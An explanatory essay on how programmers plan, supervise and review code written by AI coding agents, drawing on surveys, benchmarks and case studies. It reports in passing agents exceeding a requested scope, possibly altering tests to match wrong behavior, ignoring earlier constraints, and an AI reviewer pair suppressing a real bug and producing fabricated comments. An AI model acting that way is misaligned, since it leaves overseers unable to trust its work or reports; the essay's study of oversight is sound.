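This is good evidence that repeated comparison with a fixed specification finds mistakes that a single pass misses, but it doesn't show that the comparison finds them all. The fifth round produced only 2 corrections, but the next three produced 28, and the fifteenth produced 10 after several rounds of 3 or 4. Earlier corrections may have introduced some of the mistakes found later, and two rounds in which the same model finds nothing are weak evidence that no mistakes remain.

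Besides the specification, the project relied on the compiler to check the code and on a large set of existing tests, which covered the program's older behavior but not the new feature. Abenhaïm, who knows the codebase better than anyone, set the goal, skimmed the specification and decided when to stop.

The result is even weaker evidence about architecture, because "no bug observed" refers only to how the program behaves. Abenhaïm's evidence for a clean structure is that one later adjustment required changing only one source file and its tests. Nobody has tested whether the other changed files are now easier or harder to work on.

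Abenhaïm designed AICode, his company distributes it, and he ran and reported the test himself. He discloses this and has published more than 1,500 pages of records, but the code is closed, so outsiders can't inspect the result or repeat the work. He suggests that someone independent try the method on a public codebase. In such a trial, people could also review the finished code and count what the agent's rounds had missed.

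## How professional programmers plan and supervise an agent's work

Abenhaïm only skimmed the specification and never read the code. Most of the professional programmers researchers have observed stay much more involved, especially in design decisions.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced programmers use agents on their own tasks and surveyed 99 others for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). "Vibe" in the title means trusting an agent's code without reading it carefully. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 developers and then analyzed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026.

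Only Park and colleagues' material reflects the agents of 2026. Huang and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2025, when participants used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Dhanorkar and colleagues published their paper in June 2026 but conducted the interviews in July and August 2025.

### Who decides on the design

Huang and colleagues watched 13 programmers, of whom 11 were building new features and two were only fixing bugs. All 11 who were building features controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a human-written plan. In the survey, 50 of 99 respondents mentioned driving the architecture and requirements. No question covered this directly, so the true share may be higher.

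How closely the 13 programmers read the code depended on how well they knew the subject. The paper says that the nine working in their own field carefully reviewed every change, though it elsewhere lists one of the nine as working outside their field. Three programmers with unfamiliar tasks didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program. Two of the three refused libraries that the agent proposed installing, an architectural decision that doesn't require reading code. The remaining programmer wrote the code himself and had the agent explain the existing architecture.

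Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who explained why they make design decisions themselves. One said that an agent left alone makes an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgets it, and decides differently hours later. Another gave the example of requesting a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write code for exactly that trip, when the developer wanted a new parameter for the length of the stop. The developer may not realize until the agent has written the code that the request should have mentioned the parameter.

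### Which tasks they hand over

Huang and colleagues also went through the written survey answers and counted how many respondents described each type of task as suitable or unsuitable for an agent:

| Type of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Boilerplate (standard code that most projects need) | 25 | 0 |
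| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General refactoring | 18 | 3 |
| High-level planning, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Understanding a project's architecture | 6 | 7 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Fitting code into an existing or old codebase | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic and tasks that need domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Complex refactoring or improving the architecture | 1 | 4 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

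The respondents thought agents were good at carrying out a plan and much worse at making one. Even some who used agents for planning wanted a discussion partner to point out blind spots, and still made the decisions themselves. The low score for existing codebases matters most for architecture, because that is where a team's rules apply. One respondent complained that the agent often reimplemented functions already in the core libraries.

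These counts include only people who happened to mention a task, so they don't show what all 99 thought. The researchers also deliberately looked for AI enthusiasts, inviting 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related GitHub projects, of whom 249 responded. The favorable counts are probably too high for programmers in general. The unfavorable ones are harder to dismiss because they come from people who rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out of 6.

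Agents have improved a lot since then, and Huang and colleagues expect the suitability of some tasks for agents to change. Even in 2025, one of the programmers they observed said that agents had helped him move a project to React, a common library for web interfaces, in three days instead of about two weeks. He didn't think his team had found any bugs since.

### Four kinds of oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues divide oversight into four kinds of work, depending on when it happens:

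| Kind of oversight | What it could look like in the bookshop |
|---|---|
| A priori control, before the task | The context file states the database rule, and the agent's settings forbid deleting files |
| Co-planning, before any code | The programmer and the agent agree on which folder gets the query |
| Real-time monitoring, during the work | The programmer sees the agent open the payment code and stops it |
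| Post hoc review, afterwards | The programmer reads the changes and tries out the page |

Several developers felt that they had little control over the agent despite its settings and instructions. One reason may be that they relied mainly on prompts and made little use of standing instructions, which the more experienced participants considered essential. One participant used an agent that another team had set up and could not choose its model. But the developers' impression also fits the experiments on written rules, in which agents often followed the rules but did not do so reliably.

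The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers gave it small tasks, which it finished quickly. When something went wrong midway, correcting the agent was often inefficient. One developer found that extra context didn't correct it, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Watching an agent work can still prevent scope creep. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, includes a case where a user asked the agent to update a README and it began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

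### One feature, from the plan to a new rule

Park and colleagues took an older description of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots and adapted it to coding agents. Their version has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Developers often go back to an earlier stage, and updating assets is optional. The participants saw the older description before they drew diagrams of their own work, which may have influenced what they drew.

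Suppose the bookshop wants to email customers when a sold-out book is available again. The programmer begins with a written plan:

```
Goal: customers can ask for an email when a sold-out book is back.
Not included: text messages, changes to the basket.

1. database/  functions to save requests and list them for a book
2. server/    accept a request, using the functions from step 1
3. client/    a form for the email address on sold-out books
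4. server/    send the emails with the existing mail function

May edit: database/requests, server/book_page,
          server/deliveries, client/book_page, and their tests
Do not touch server/payments. Add no libraries.

A step is done when its tests and the import checker pass
and no other file has changed.

Do only step 1 now.
```

Many agents can draft such a plan. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose planning component has no tools for writing files, so it can't start coding early. The programmer then approves the plan or sends it back with comments. Some of the developers on Reddit had the agent ask them about missing details, and others had one model write the plan and another criticize it until the two agreed.

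The plan's boundaries also follow advice from Reddit. One developer lists what the agent must not start, rewrite or change. Another defines a finished task as "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". That wording limits scope creep but doesn't protect the architecture, because the agent could put a database query in file X, where it doesn't belong, and still meet both conditions. So the bookshop's plan also requires the import checker to pass.

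The last line of the plan reflects a habit Huang and colleagues observed in programmers, who gave the agent only a few steps at a time. Two programmers had plans of 70 and 71 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across all 13 programmers, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. One prompt listed three steps for a feature that lets users score annotations, and ended with a request to "do just step 1 now". Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a small step touches fewer files and leaves the agent fewer decisions to make.

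The rest of the work might go like this:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monitor | During step 1, the programmer skims the agent's messages and sees nothing unusual |
| Wait | During step 2, the programmer plans another feature |
| Review | After step 3, the programmer notices that the client has its own copy of the server's check for valid email addresses |
| Teach | The programmer tells the agent to move the check to a new folder, `shared/`, that both sides can use, and to remove the copy |
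| Manual fix | The programmer rewords the form by hand, which is quicker than writing a prompt |
| Update assets | The programmer records the lesson for later sessions |

As with the list of delivery countries, the agent broke no rule by copying the check, because the plan didn't allow it to edit a shared folder. The programmer therefore has to extend the list of permitted files as well as point out the mistake. Developers in Park and colleagues' study also said they often correct an agent because of something they had left out.

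The lesson could become three lines in the context file:

```
Code that client/ and server/ both need goes in shared/.
Do not copy it, because the copies will drift apart.
shared/ must not import client/ or server/.
```

The last line can also go into the import checker. Without that line, the client could reach the server's code through the shared folder. The line about copying is harder to check with a program, so it remains a written instruction. It is still worth recording, because Tang and colleagues found that problems between developers and agents persist across neighboring sessions in the same project.

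The plan usually doesn't last. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 GitHub projects in May for plans saved in the folders that agentic coding tools use. They found 85 plans in ten projects, 66 of them in a single project. The plans mostly contained steps, file locations and tests, and people had changed only seven of them after the first commit. Other teams may keep plans on their own computers or in other folders. If a plan contains the reason for a design decision, somebody should copy that reason to a place where later sessions will find it.

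### Shortcuts

Checking everything takes a lot of time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers use instead. Each can hide a problem with the architecture:

| Shortcut | How it could fail in the bookshop |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The plan puts the query in the database folder, but the agent writes it in the server |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The query works, so every test passes |
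| Skimming the changes and the agent's summary | One forbidden import is easy to miss among forty changed files |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The programmer doesn't know how email libraries work and accepts a second one that the shop doesn't need |

One developer said nobody would need to look at the source code if the tests were guaranteed to capture everything the designers wanted. Such tests would cover the code's behavior but not its structure. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of work, not laziness. An import checker would make the first three shortcuts safer, at least for dependency rules.

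Developers also supervise agents more closely when more is at stake. One approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, where the design didn't matter.

### Supervising less closely in 2026

In the Reddit discussions, Park and colleagues identified three broader strategies developers use to save effort. Developers put more work into the plan, let other agents do some of the supervision, and turn repeated corrections into reusable rules or programs.

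Some programmers reported very good results with little supervision while the agent worked. One said that a strong plan let agents run "for days without interruption" and still produce clean code. Another wrote that the agent could do everything in one pass if the plan for the architecture and tests was tight enough.

Other agents can take over much of the routine supervision. One developer had agents watch for other agents that got stuck, and another had an adviser agent send problems back to the agent writing the code until the adviser found no more. Developers who got tired of repeating themselves wrote programs to do the checking. One built a linter for the comments he kept making in reviews, and another set up a script that runs the most relevant test after each edit.

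These accounts resemble those of Lopopolo, Davis and colleagues, and Abenhaïm, who also read little or none of the code. In all of them, people instead put a lot of work into specifications, tests, checks or instructions. The accounts are good evidence that working software no longer always requires the step-by-step supervision of 2025. They are weaker evidence about whether the code still has the structure the team intended, because the posts include no code or measurements.

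The discussions are also not a representative sample. Park and colleagues chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, and 96 of the 102 came from forums devoted to Claude Code or Codex. Developers who tried an agent and gave up are unlikely to post there. Even in these threads, one developer wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand, partly to understand what the agent was building.

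### What experiments have measured

Programmers can be wrong about what helps them. Huang and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks with or without AI tools. The developers estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster, but they were actually 19% slower. Those tools are now outdated, and newer ones may not slow developers down, but a good experience with a practice is still weak evidence that it works. Park and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether more planning reduces corrections or improves the code.

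One experiment, *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), did test human plans. It gave agents 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average, and compared several kinds of help. In the self-correction condition, the agent saw the test results and tried again, for up to three rounds. In the plan condition, it got the key steps in advance, without any code. In the guidance condition, it could ask a person for help up to three times, and the person explained what to do next but provided no code.

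| | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Time | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 15.0% | 9 min | 16.7% | 18 min |
| Self-correction | 40.0% | 27 min | 55.0% | 44 min |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 11 min | 58.3% | 15 min |
| Human guidance | 45.0% | 26 min | 58.3% | 40 min |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22 min | 61.7% | 35 min |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which all tests passed. The agents did best with human help, but the paper's abstract exaggerates the difference by calling the gains from self-correction marginal. Self-correction more than doubled both agents' success rates, and the plan beat it by less than one task out of 20.

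The savings in time are more convincing. With a plan, the agents did about as well as with self-correction but took only 35 to 40% as long, and they saw no test results. These times can hardly include writing the plan, since Claude Code was faster with a plan than without one. Feng and colleagues' plans could also draw on the working solution they had prepared for every task, which a programmer with a new task doesn't have. The benchmark scores only test results, so the comparison doesn't cover architecture.

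The benefit probably came from what the people knew, since a plan is not enough by itself. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models keep their own plan as they worked. This raised the success rate of weaker models. It hardly changed the success rate of stronger ones, and mainly saved money because they did less redundant checking after editing.

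Giving the agent its instructions in pieces doesn't seem to help by itself either. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 101 tasks. The agent either had the complete specification from the start or received it gradually from a simulated user, who sometimes made corrections or changed a requirement. Averaged over 11 models in Claude Code, the agents succeeded in 47.4% of runs with the full specification and 46.8% with the simulated user. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' result, because their human helpers contributed knowledge that wasn't in the task, while the simulated user mostly gave the same information in stages.

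RealCLI also shows a risk of working in steps. When the user changed the requirements several times, the agents responded properly in 98.8% of cases but kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% and recognized that the task had grown beyond its original scope in 51.7%. An agent's assurances do little to help programmers catch these violations. In about half of the cases where the finished work violated an earlier constraint and Liu and colleagues could also judge the conversation, the agent had communicated well throughout.

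A programmer who works one step at a time should therefore repeat the boundaries with each step, as some of the developers on Reddit do by referring back to the plan. In the bookshop example, the agent reads "add no libraries" before step 1, but the instruction doesn't matter until step 4, when the agent has to send emails and a ready-made package would make that easier.

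## Reviewing architecture when code arrives faster than people can read

Even when a programmer plans a change well, somebody has to decide whether the result belongs in the codebase. In most teams, a reviewer decides by reading the pull request, and agents have given reviewers far more to read.

### How much a person can read

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, nearly all of whom also use them every day. One said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines but now contain 10,000 or 20,000, and that "there is really no way to read it."

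A rough calculation supports this. Citing a 2006 study, Duerschmid, in *Modern Code Review*, writes that reviewers become much less effective when a pull request exceeds 200 to 400 lines, and that a session should last no more than 60 to 90 minutes. If a reviewer gets through 400 lines per session, the week looks like this:

| Lines per week | Sessions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
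| 10,000 | 25 | 25 to 37.5 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 50 to 75 |

Few people have that much time. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, enough for at most 4,000 lines at this pace. Splitting the work into smaller pull requests makes each one easier to read but doesn't change the total number of lines to review.

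The participant's example may be extreme, though, and it isn't clear whether the commits came from one person or a team. Ten reviewers could split 10,000 lines and each finish in under four hours. Figures from Meta are less dramatic. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%, so each developer produced about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes that got a timely review fell.

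A November survey by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, shows how teams are coping. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports these answers from 377 engineers and engineering leaders:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand | 82% |
| The organization relies on AI agents to review the code they wrote | 47% |
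| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's architectural impact | 18% |
| The organization has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code | 14% |

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck. But the 82% suggests that most teams still read the code. The bigger problem for architecture is that so few reviewers know enough to judge the code's structure.

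### What reviewers catch that tests miss

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Whitfill and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

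Because maintainers can also disagree about good code, the researchers included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so the researchers treated 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34 / 68 = 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Their main reasons were that patches didn't fix the problem properly, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

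The agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a rejection. The models are also old, and newer ones probably do better. Code quality is a broad category, so these results don't show how many rejections concerned architecture. But they are consistent with results from the SWE-Shield benchmark, where more than a quarter of the patches that passed the tests violated a design constraint.

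In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers agreed that their reviews had shifted to higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Part of the reason is that design discussions now happen later. Forty-four percent said that code authors discuss the design with them less in advance than they used to, while 20% disagreed.

It is less clear that the code itself has become worse in this respect. A third of respondents said that code breaks architectural or stylistic conventions in at least half of their reviews, but 34% thought this happened less often than before AI tools and 33% thought more often. There was weak evidence that code now reimplements something the codebase already has more often than before.

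Reviewers can also miss an architectural mistake in code they have read. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a position paper, describes a case much like the bookshop's misplaced query, in which an agent adds a cache to speed up a product catalog. The reviewer sees one new import and one query, and the tests pass, so only someone who knows the architectural rule being broken would object.

### Losing the knowledge that review depends on

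Reviewers learn such rules partly by reading other people's changes. One developer told Newman and colleagues that code review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". If reviewers skim because there is too much code, they learn less about the system and are less prepared for the next review. *Beyond the 'Diff'* describes this as a loop in which undetected drift makes the code harder to understand and further drift harder to detect.

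Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before anyone can explain it or change it safely. Their participants often knew they were doing this. One compared a piece of AI-generated code to a landmine that might eventually explode, but felt there was no choice but to continue. Another had found the same thousand lines in two places because the agent had written a new version without removing the old one.

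A July study by Balepur and colleagues, *(Im)Paired Programming*, suggests that the loss of understanding has practical consequences. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) reports that coding agents helped participants complete an initial task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when the participants later had to extend the program without an agent.

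In practice, a programmer would usually use an agent for the extension too, and that may be enough to get the new feature working. Some of the teams Lyu and colleagues interviewed already give bugs they can't understand back to an agent and then run the tests. But a reviewer deciding whether the bookshop's basket should depend on its book page needs to know what each part is for. Naur called this kind of knowledge a theory of the program.

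In Newman and colleagues' survey, 43% said code review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the codebase, but 38% disagreed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents agreed more clearly that review had become less useful for mentoring (62% agreed and 19% disagreed). If they are right, newer programmers may be affected most, because they have not yet built up the knowledge that experienced reviewers rely on.

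### AI reviewers

Agents can read 20,000 lines easily, so many teams have them review code as well. In the same survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for their own reviews. Of those who answered questions about its effects, 78% thought it had made their reviews better and 68% thought it had made them faster.

However, those who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than the others, probably because people with too many reviews are more likely to turn to AI. More than half of the AI users said that AI comments missed some of the important problems in at least half of their reviews.

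Using several different reviewers can catch more problems. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026), a software engineer, describes another engineer's test of four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 different places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were flagged by only one reviewer. Osmani takes this as a reason to combine tools that work differently. It is also a reason not to rely too much on a clean result, because a fifth reviewer would probably have found many more problems unless most of the findings were false alarms.

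#### A reviewer that changes the architecture

An AI reviewer may also be biased toward certain code structures. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, tested this in October by having Claude Opus 4.8 add sixty business rules, one after another, to the same web service in two architectures. In the version built with Spring, a common Java framework, the agent adds each rule as a statement in an existing function. In the OfficeFloor version, each rule is a separate function that the agent connects to a chain of others.

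The agent worked under five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent got besides the request |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Prompt | A paragraph asking for well-structured code |
| Quality gate | One round of refactoring if the change got a poor automatic grade |
| Formula | The formula behind the grade |
| AI reviewer | Comments from a second agent that had read the change |

With ten runs for every combination, the agent implemented 6,000 changes. Sagenschneider measured both the total complexity of the code and its placement, such as how much of it was concentrated in a few files. To see how far the instructions could move a measure, he divided the gap between the highest and lowest averages by the overall average. With invented numbers:

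```
share of the complexity in the largest file,
under four different instructions:   20%, 30%, 30%, 40%

spread = (40 - 20) / 30 ≈ 0.67
```

Total complexity varied little, but its placement varied more. Across the first four conditions, the spread on eleven measures of placement was 2.7 to 10 times as large for the Spring version as for the OfficeFloor version. Only the AI reviewer noticeably changed placement in both versions. In the OfficeFloor version, it led the agent to concentrate more code in fewer places, though the number of files and the dependencies between classes stayed about the same.

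This isn't necessarily bad, since the more concentrated code did better on Sagenschneider's measures of comprehension, cost and time. But in most comparisons, the chance of the code still passing all the tests so far fell, even though the agent almost always implemented each rule correctly. The experiment covered one model and one part of one program, and Sagenschneider works on OfficeFloor, so he has an interest in how it compares with Spring.

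The reviewer in the experiment judged cohesion and structure in its own words. A team that has chosen a particular structure should therefore probably describe it in the reviewer's instructions, or the reviewer may gradually replace it with another. Newman and colleagues asked developers about AI review, and more than half had given reviewers instructions specific to their team or codebase, or had seen others do so.

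#### Two reviewers that agree too easily

Another idea is to have a second AI check the first one's review. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, paired a reviewer with a critic, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had them discuss a change until they agreed. They tried this on 100 real pull requests and compared the resulting comments with those of the human reviewers. The score, called F1, is high only if the AI finds most of what the humans found and adds few other comments:

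| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Reviewer and critic | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic who must give evidence | 0.533 |

The pair initially did worse than a single reviewer. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer dismissed the objection without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. In another case, the critic agreed with all of the reviewer's vague suspicions and added one of its own. Another model judged three of the five resulting comments to be fabricated.

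Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions to make the critic say whether an objection rested on specific code. If it didn't, the reviewer had to find code that settled the matter. This gave the best score, but they wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Scoring against human comments may also penalize an AI for finding a real problem the humans missed.

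Vague comments are riskier when they go directly to a coding agent. A person can ignore a reviewer's question, but an agent may take it as an instruction to change the code, as Kimi K3 did with a user's question. It is safer to have the agent answer such questions before it changes any code.

### An operator who could not read the code

Ferris and Bonilla describe a case in which reading the code was never an option. A woman without formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build and run a system for a healthcare practice, including scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. They interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

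She delegated the programming and most of the technical review, but not the decisions with lasting consequences:

| What agents did | What the operator did |
|---|---|
| Proposed an approach and wrote the code | Described each feature and approved or changed the approach |
| Reviewed each change in a fresh session, without the first agent's conversation | Tried out the change on a private test version |
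| Inspected larger parts of the system for missed problems | Decided what to do about difficult recommendations |
| Suggested lessons for later sessions | Decided which lessons entered the project's rulebook |
| Prepared changes for release | Approved every release to the live system |

The agents also had no access to the practice's real data, because the system's architecture and its file permissions kept them out.

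This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. It worked less well for things she could know about only through other programs:

- Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result.
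- A monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The missing results are easy to overlook. Suppose a system has 100 checks, of which 88 pass, 2 fail and 10 never run:

```
pass rate among checks that ran:   88 / 90  ≈ 98%
pass rate among all checks:        88 / 100 = 88%
```

An import checker can fail in the same way. If somebody renames the bookshop's `client/` folder to `web/`, the rule that `client/` must not import `server/` no longer applies to any file. The checker reports no violations, so everybody assumes the rule still holds. A checker should therefore report how many files each rule covered and fail if any rule covered none.

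The operator said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had specific failures recreated on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them. When Ferris and Bonilla compared her collection of checks with four outside lists of security concerns, it covered 69 of 84 items. That is a good result for someone without formal training, but the case doesn't show whether the system was secure, whether her workflow reduced defects, or whether the code is well structured. The AI reviewers mostly came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

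### How much of the code people should read

Practitioners disagree strongly about what to do. Some want a person to read every change. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from Debian, which develops a version of Linux, and OWASP, a software security organization. Both sets require a person to review every pull request, for reasons of security and responsibility.

Russo (2026), in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, shows that this is compatible with heavy use of agents. Russo leads an engineering team at the video company HeyGen and no longer writes code by hand. He often sees the code for the first time in the pull request, but reads it as he always has. To keep the reading manageable, he divides the work into small pull requests when he plans it. He also finds that agents are bad at recognizing when existing code needs restructuring instead of another addition, and this is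 hard to judge without looking at the code.

In *Make the change easy, then make the easy change*, Dudycz (2026) says he was never very fond of pull requests but has always defended code review. He quotes G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it there. The reasons for code review include finding mistakes, spreading knowledge and making somebody responsible. A team that stops reading code has to do all of these in some other way.

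The weakness of this position is that requiring people to read everything doesn't give them more time to do it. A reviewer who skims 2,000 lines and approves them has followed the rule but provided little protection.

Osmani therefore thinks the time when a person could read every line "is over". He still objects to leaving everything to agents, because models that write, review and judge code tend to miss the same things. He thinks people should decide whether a change is worth making, remain accountable for it, and spend their reading time on changes where a mistake would do serious harm. In *SCOPE*, Greiler similarly proposes that a team decide how much oversight a change needs, based partly on its risk, before anyone implements it.

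Meta has tried something like this with a system called RADAR, which estimates the risk of each change. Changes with a low enough score go through automatic checks and an AI review instead of waiting for a person. Nagappan reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Developers later reversed the merged changes a third as often as others, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

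These comparisons are weak evidence of the automatic review's quality, because RADAR picks changes that are already unlikely to cause trouble. But they show that a company can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents.

A change with a low risk of incidents can still damage the architecture. The bookshop's first misplaced query would have looked very safe, and nobody had a reason to reverse it. A team that uses risk to decide which changes to read should therefore count structural changes as a separate risk. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, comes close to this in his comments to Kerner. He would send changes to payment logic, access rights, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area.

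Others want to stop reading code altogether. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) explains that once agents write all the code in such "software factories", human review limits the speed of the whole process, so the team relies on automatic checks instead. Abenhaïm's change to AICode, which nobody read, shows that this approach can produce working software.

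A participant in Lyu and colleagues' study compared AI to compilers. Programmers once wanted to check the machine code that compilers produced, and now hardly anyone does. Ferris and Bonilla find the comparison useful but limited. A compiler translates precise instructions, whereas an agent has to guess what an incomplete request means and can change its own tests.

The same participant would go further and keep only the specifications, the tests and the infrastructure, and have an agent regenerate the code when needed. If code is that easy to replace, its internal structure matters much less. But this depends on a specification that includes everything the program has to do, and old programs often contain behavior that nobody wrote down. In *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, Eisele (2026) repeats his earlier argument that working with agents requires enough specification to check whether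 the code is correct. A team also can't regenerate its customers' data or the interfaces that other companies' programs already use.

How well this approach works probably depends on the project. Osmani describes a developer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. The developer writes detailed plans beforehand, runs an automatic review before merging, and works alone on software without a long history. Cate points out that most teams aren't starting from scratch, and compares their situation to roads that self-driving cars share with human drivers.

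Some of the disagreement is about what review is for. Laycock (2026) suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that teams may have been using it to solve the wrong problems. Beck, who works alone with an AI, writes in *Party of one for code review* that review is still useful for checking that a change does what he intended and that the codebase remains easy to change. Tests can do much of the first check. The second is about architecture and doesn't require reading every line.

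### Where to look first

A reviewer with limited time can start with the parts of a change that affect the structure. Programs can find many of these, but a person still has to judge them:

| Look at first | Example in the bookshop | What a program can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dependencies | The basket now imports the book page | List every new import between parts | Whether one part should rely on the other |
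| New modules | A new folder named `server/stock_tools/` | List new files and folders | Whether the code already had a natural place |
| Changed interfaces | The database folder now exports `run(query)` | List functions that other parts can newly use | Whether the function lets them get around a rule |
| Duplicated logic | Two queries count the available copies | Find passages with similar text | Whether two different passages do the same job |

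For a large pull request, a team could have a program compare the dependency graphs before and after the change and print a short summary:

```
31 files changed, 2,140 lines

New dependencies    server/basket -> server/book_page
                    server/book_page -> server/basket  (circular)
New modules         none
Changed interfaces  database/ now exports run(query)
Similar code        server/staff_list, lines 12-40
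                    server/book_page, lines 8-36
```

At 400 lines per session, this pull request would take more than five sessions to read in full. The summary takes a minute to read and directs the reviewer to four places in the code. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. A list like this would give them a place to start.

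New dependencies are a good starting point because a program can find nearly all the ones that use import statements. Changed interfaces deserve particular care because other code soon relies on them, which makes the changes hard to reverse. Duplicated logic is the hardest to find automatically. A program that compares text will detect a copied function, but it may miss two queries that count the same books in different ways. An AI reviewer can help if instructed to search the codebase for existing code that does the same job.

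Changes to the import checker's settings and the context file also belong on the list. Osmani recommends reading changes to tests more carefully than the code, because an agent may alter a test to match incorrect behavior.

Pull requests often omit the reason for a structural change. Osmani suggests having the agent record what it was trying to do and which alternatives it rejected. In the example from *Beyond the 'Diff'*, the agent explains in its plan that querying the database directly would be faster. A reviewer who reads that explanation will notice the broken rule much sooner than one who sees only the query. The record may be incomplete or wrong, so it can help reviewers find a problem but can't show that there is none.

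The summary will also miss problems that involve no new import or folder, such as the staff discount rule in the bookshop's page-drawing code. To find out how often this happens, a reviewer could choose a few of the seemingly harmless changes at random each week and read them in full.
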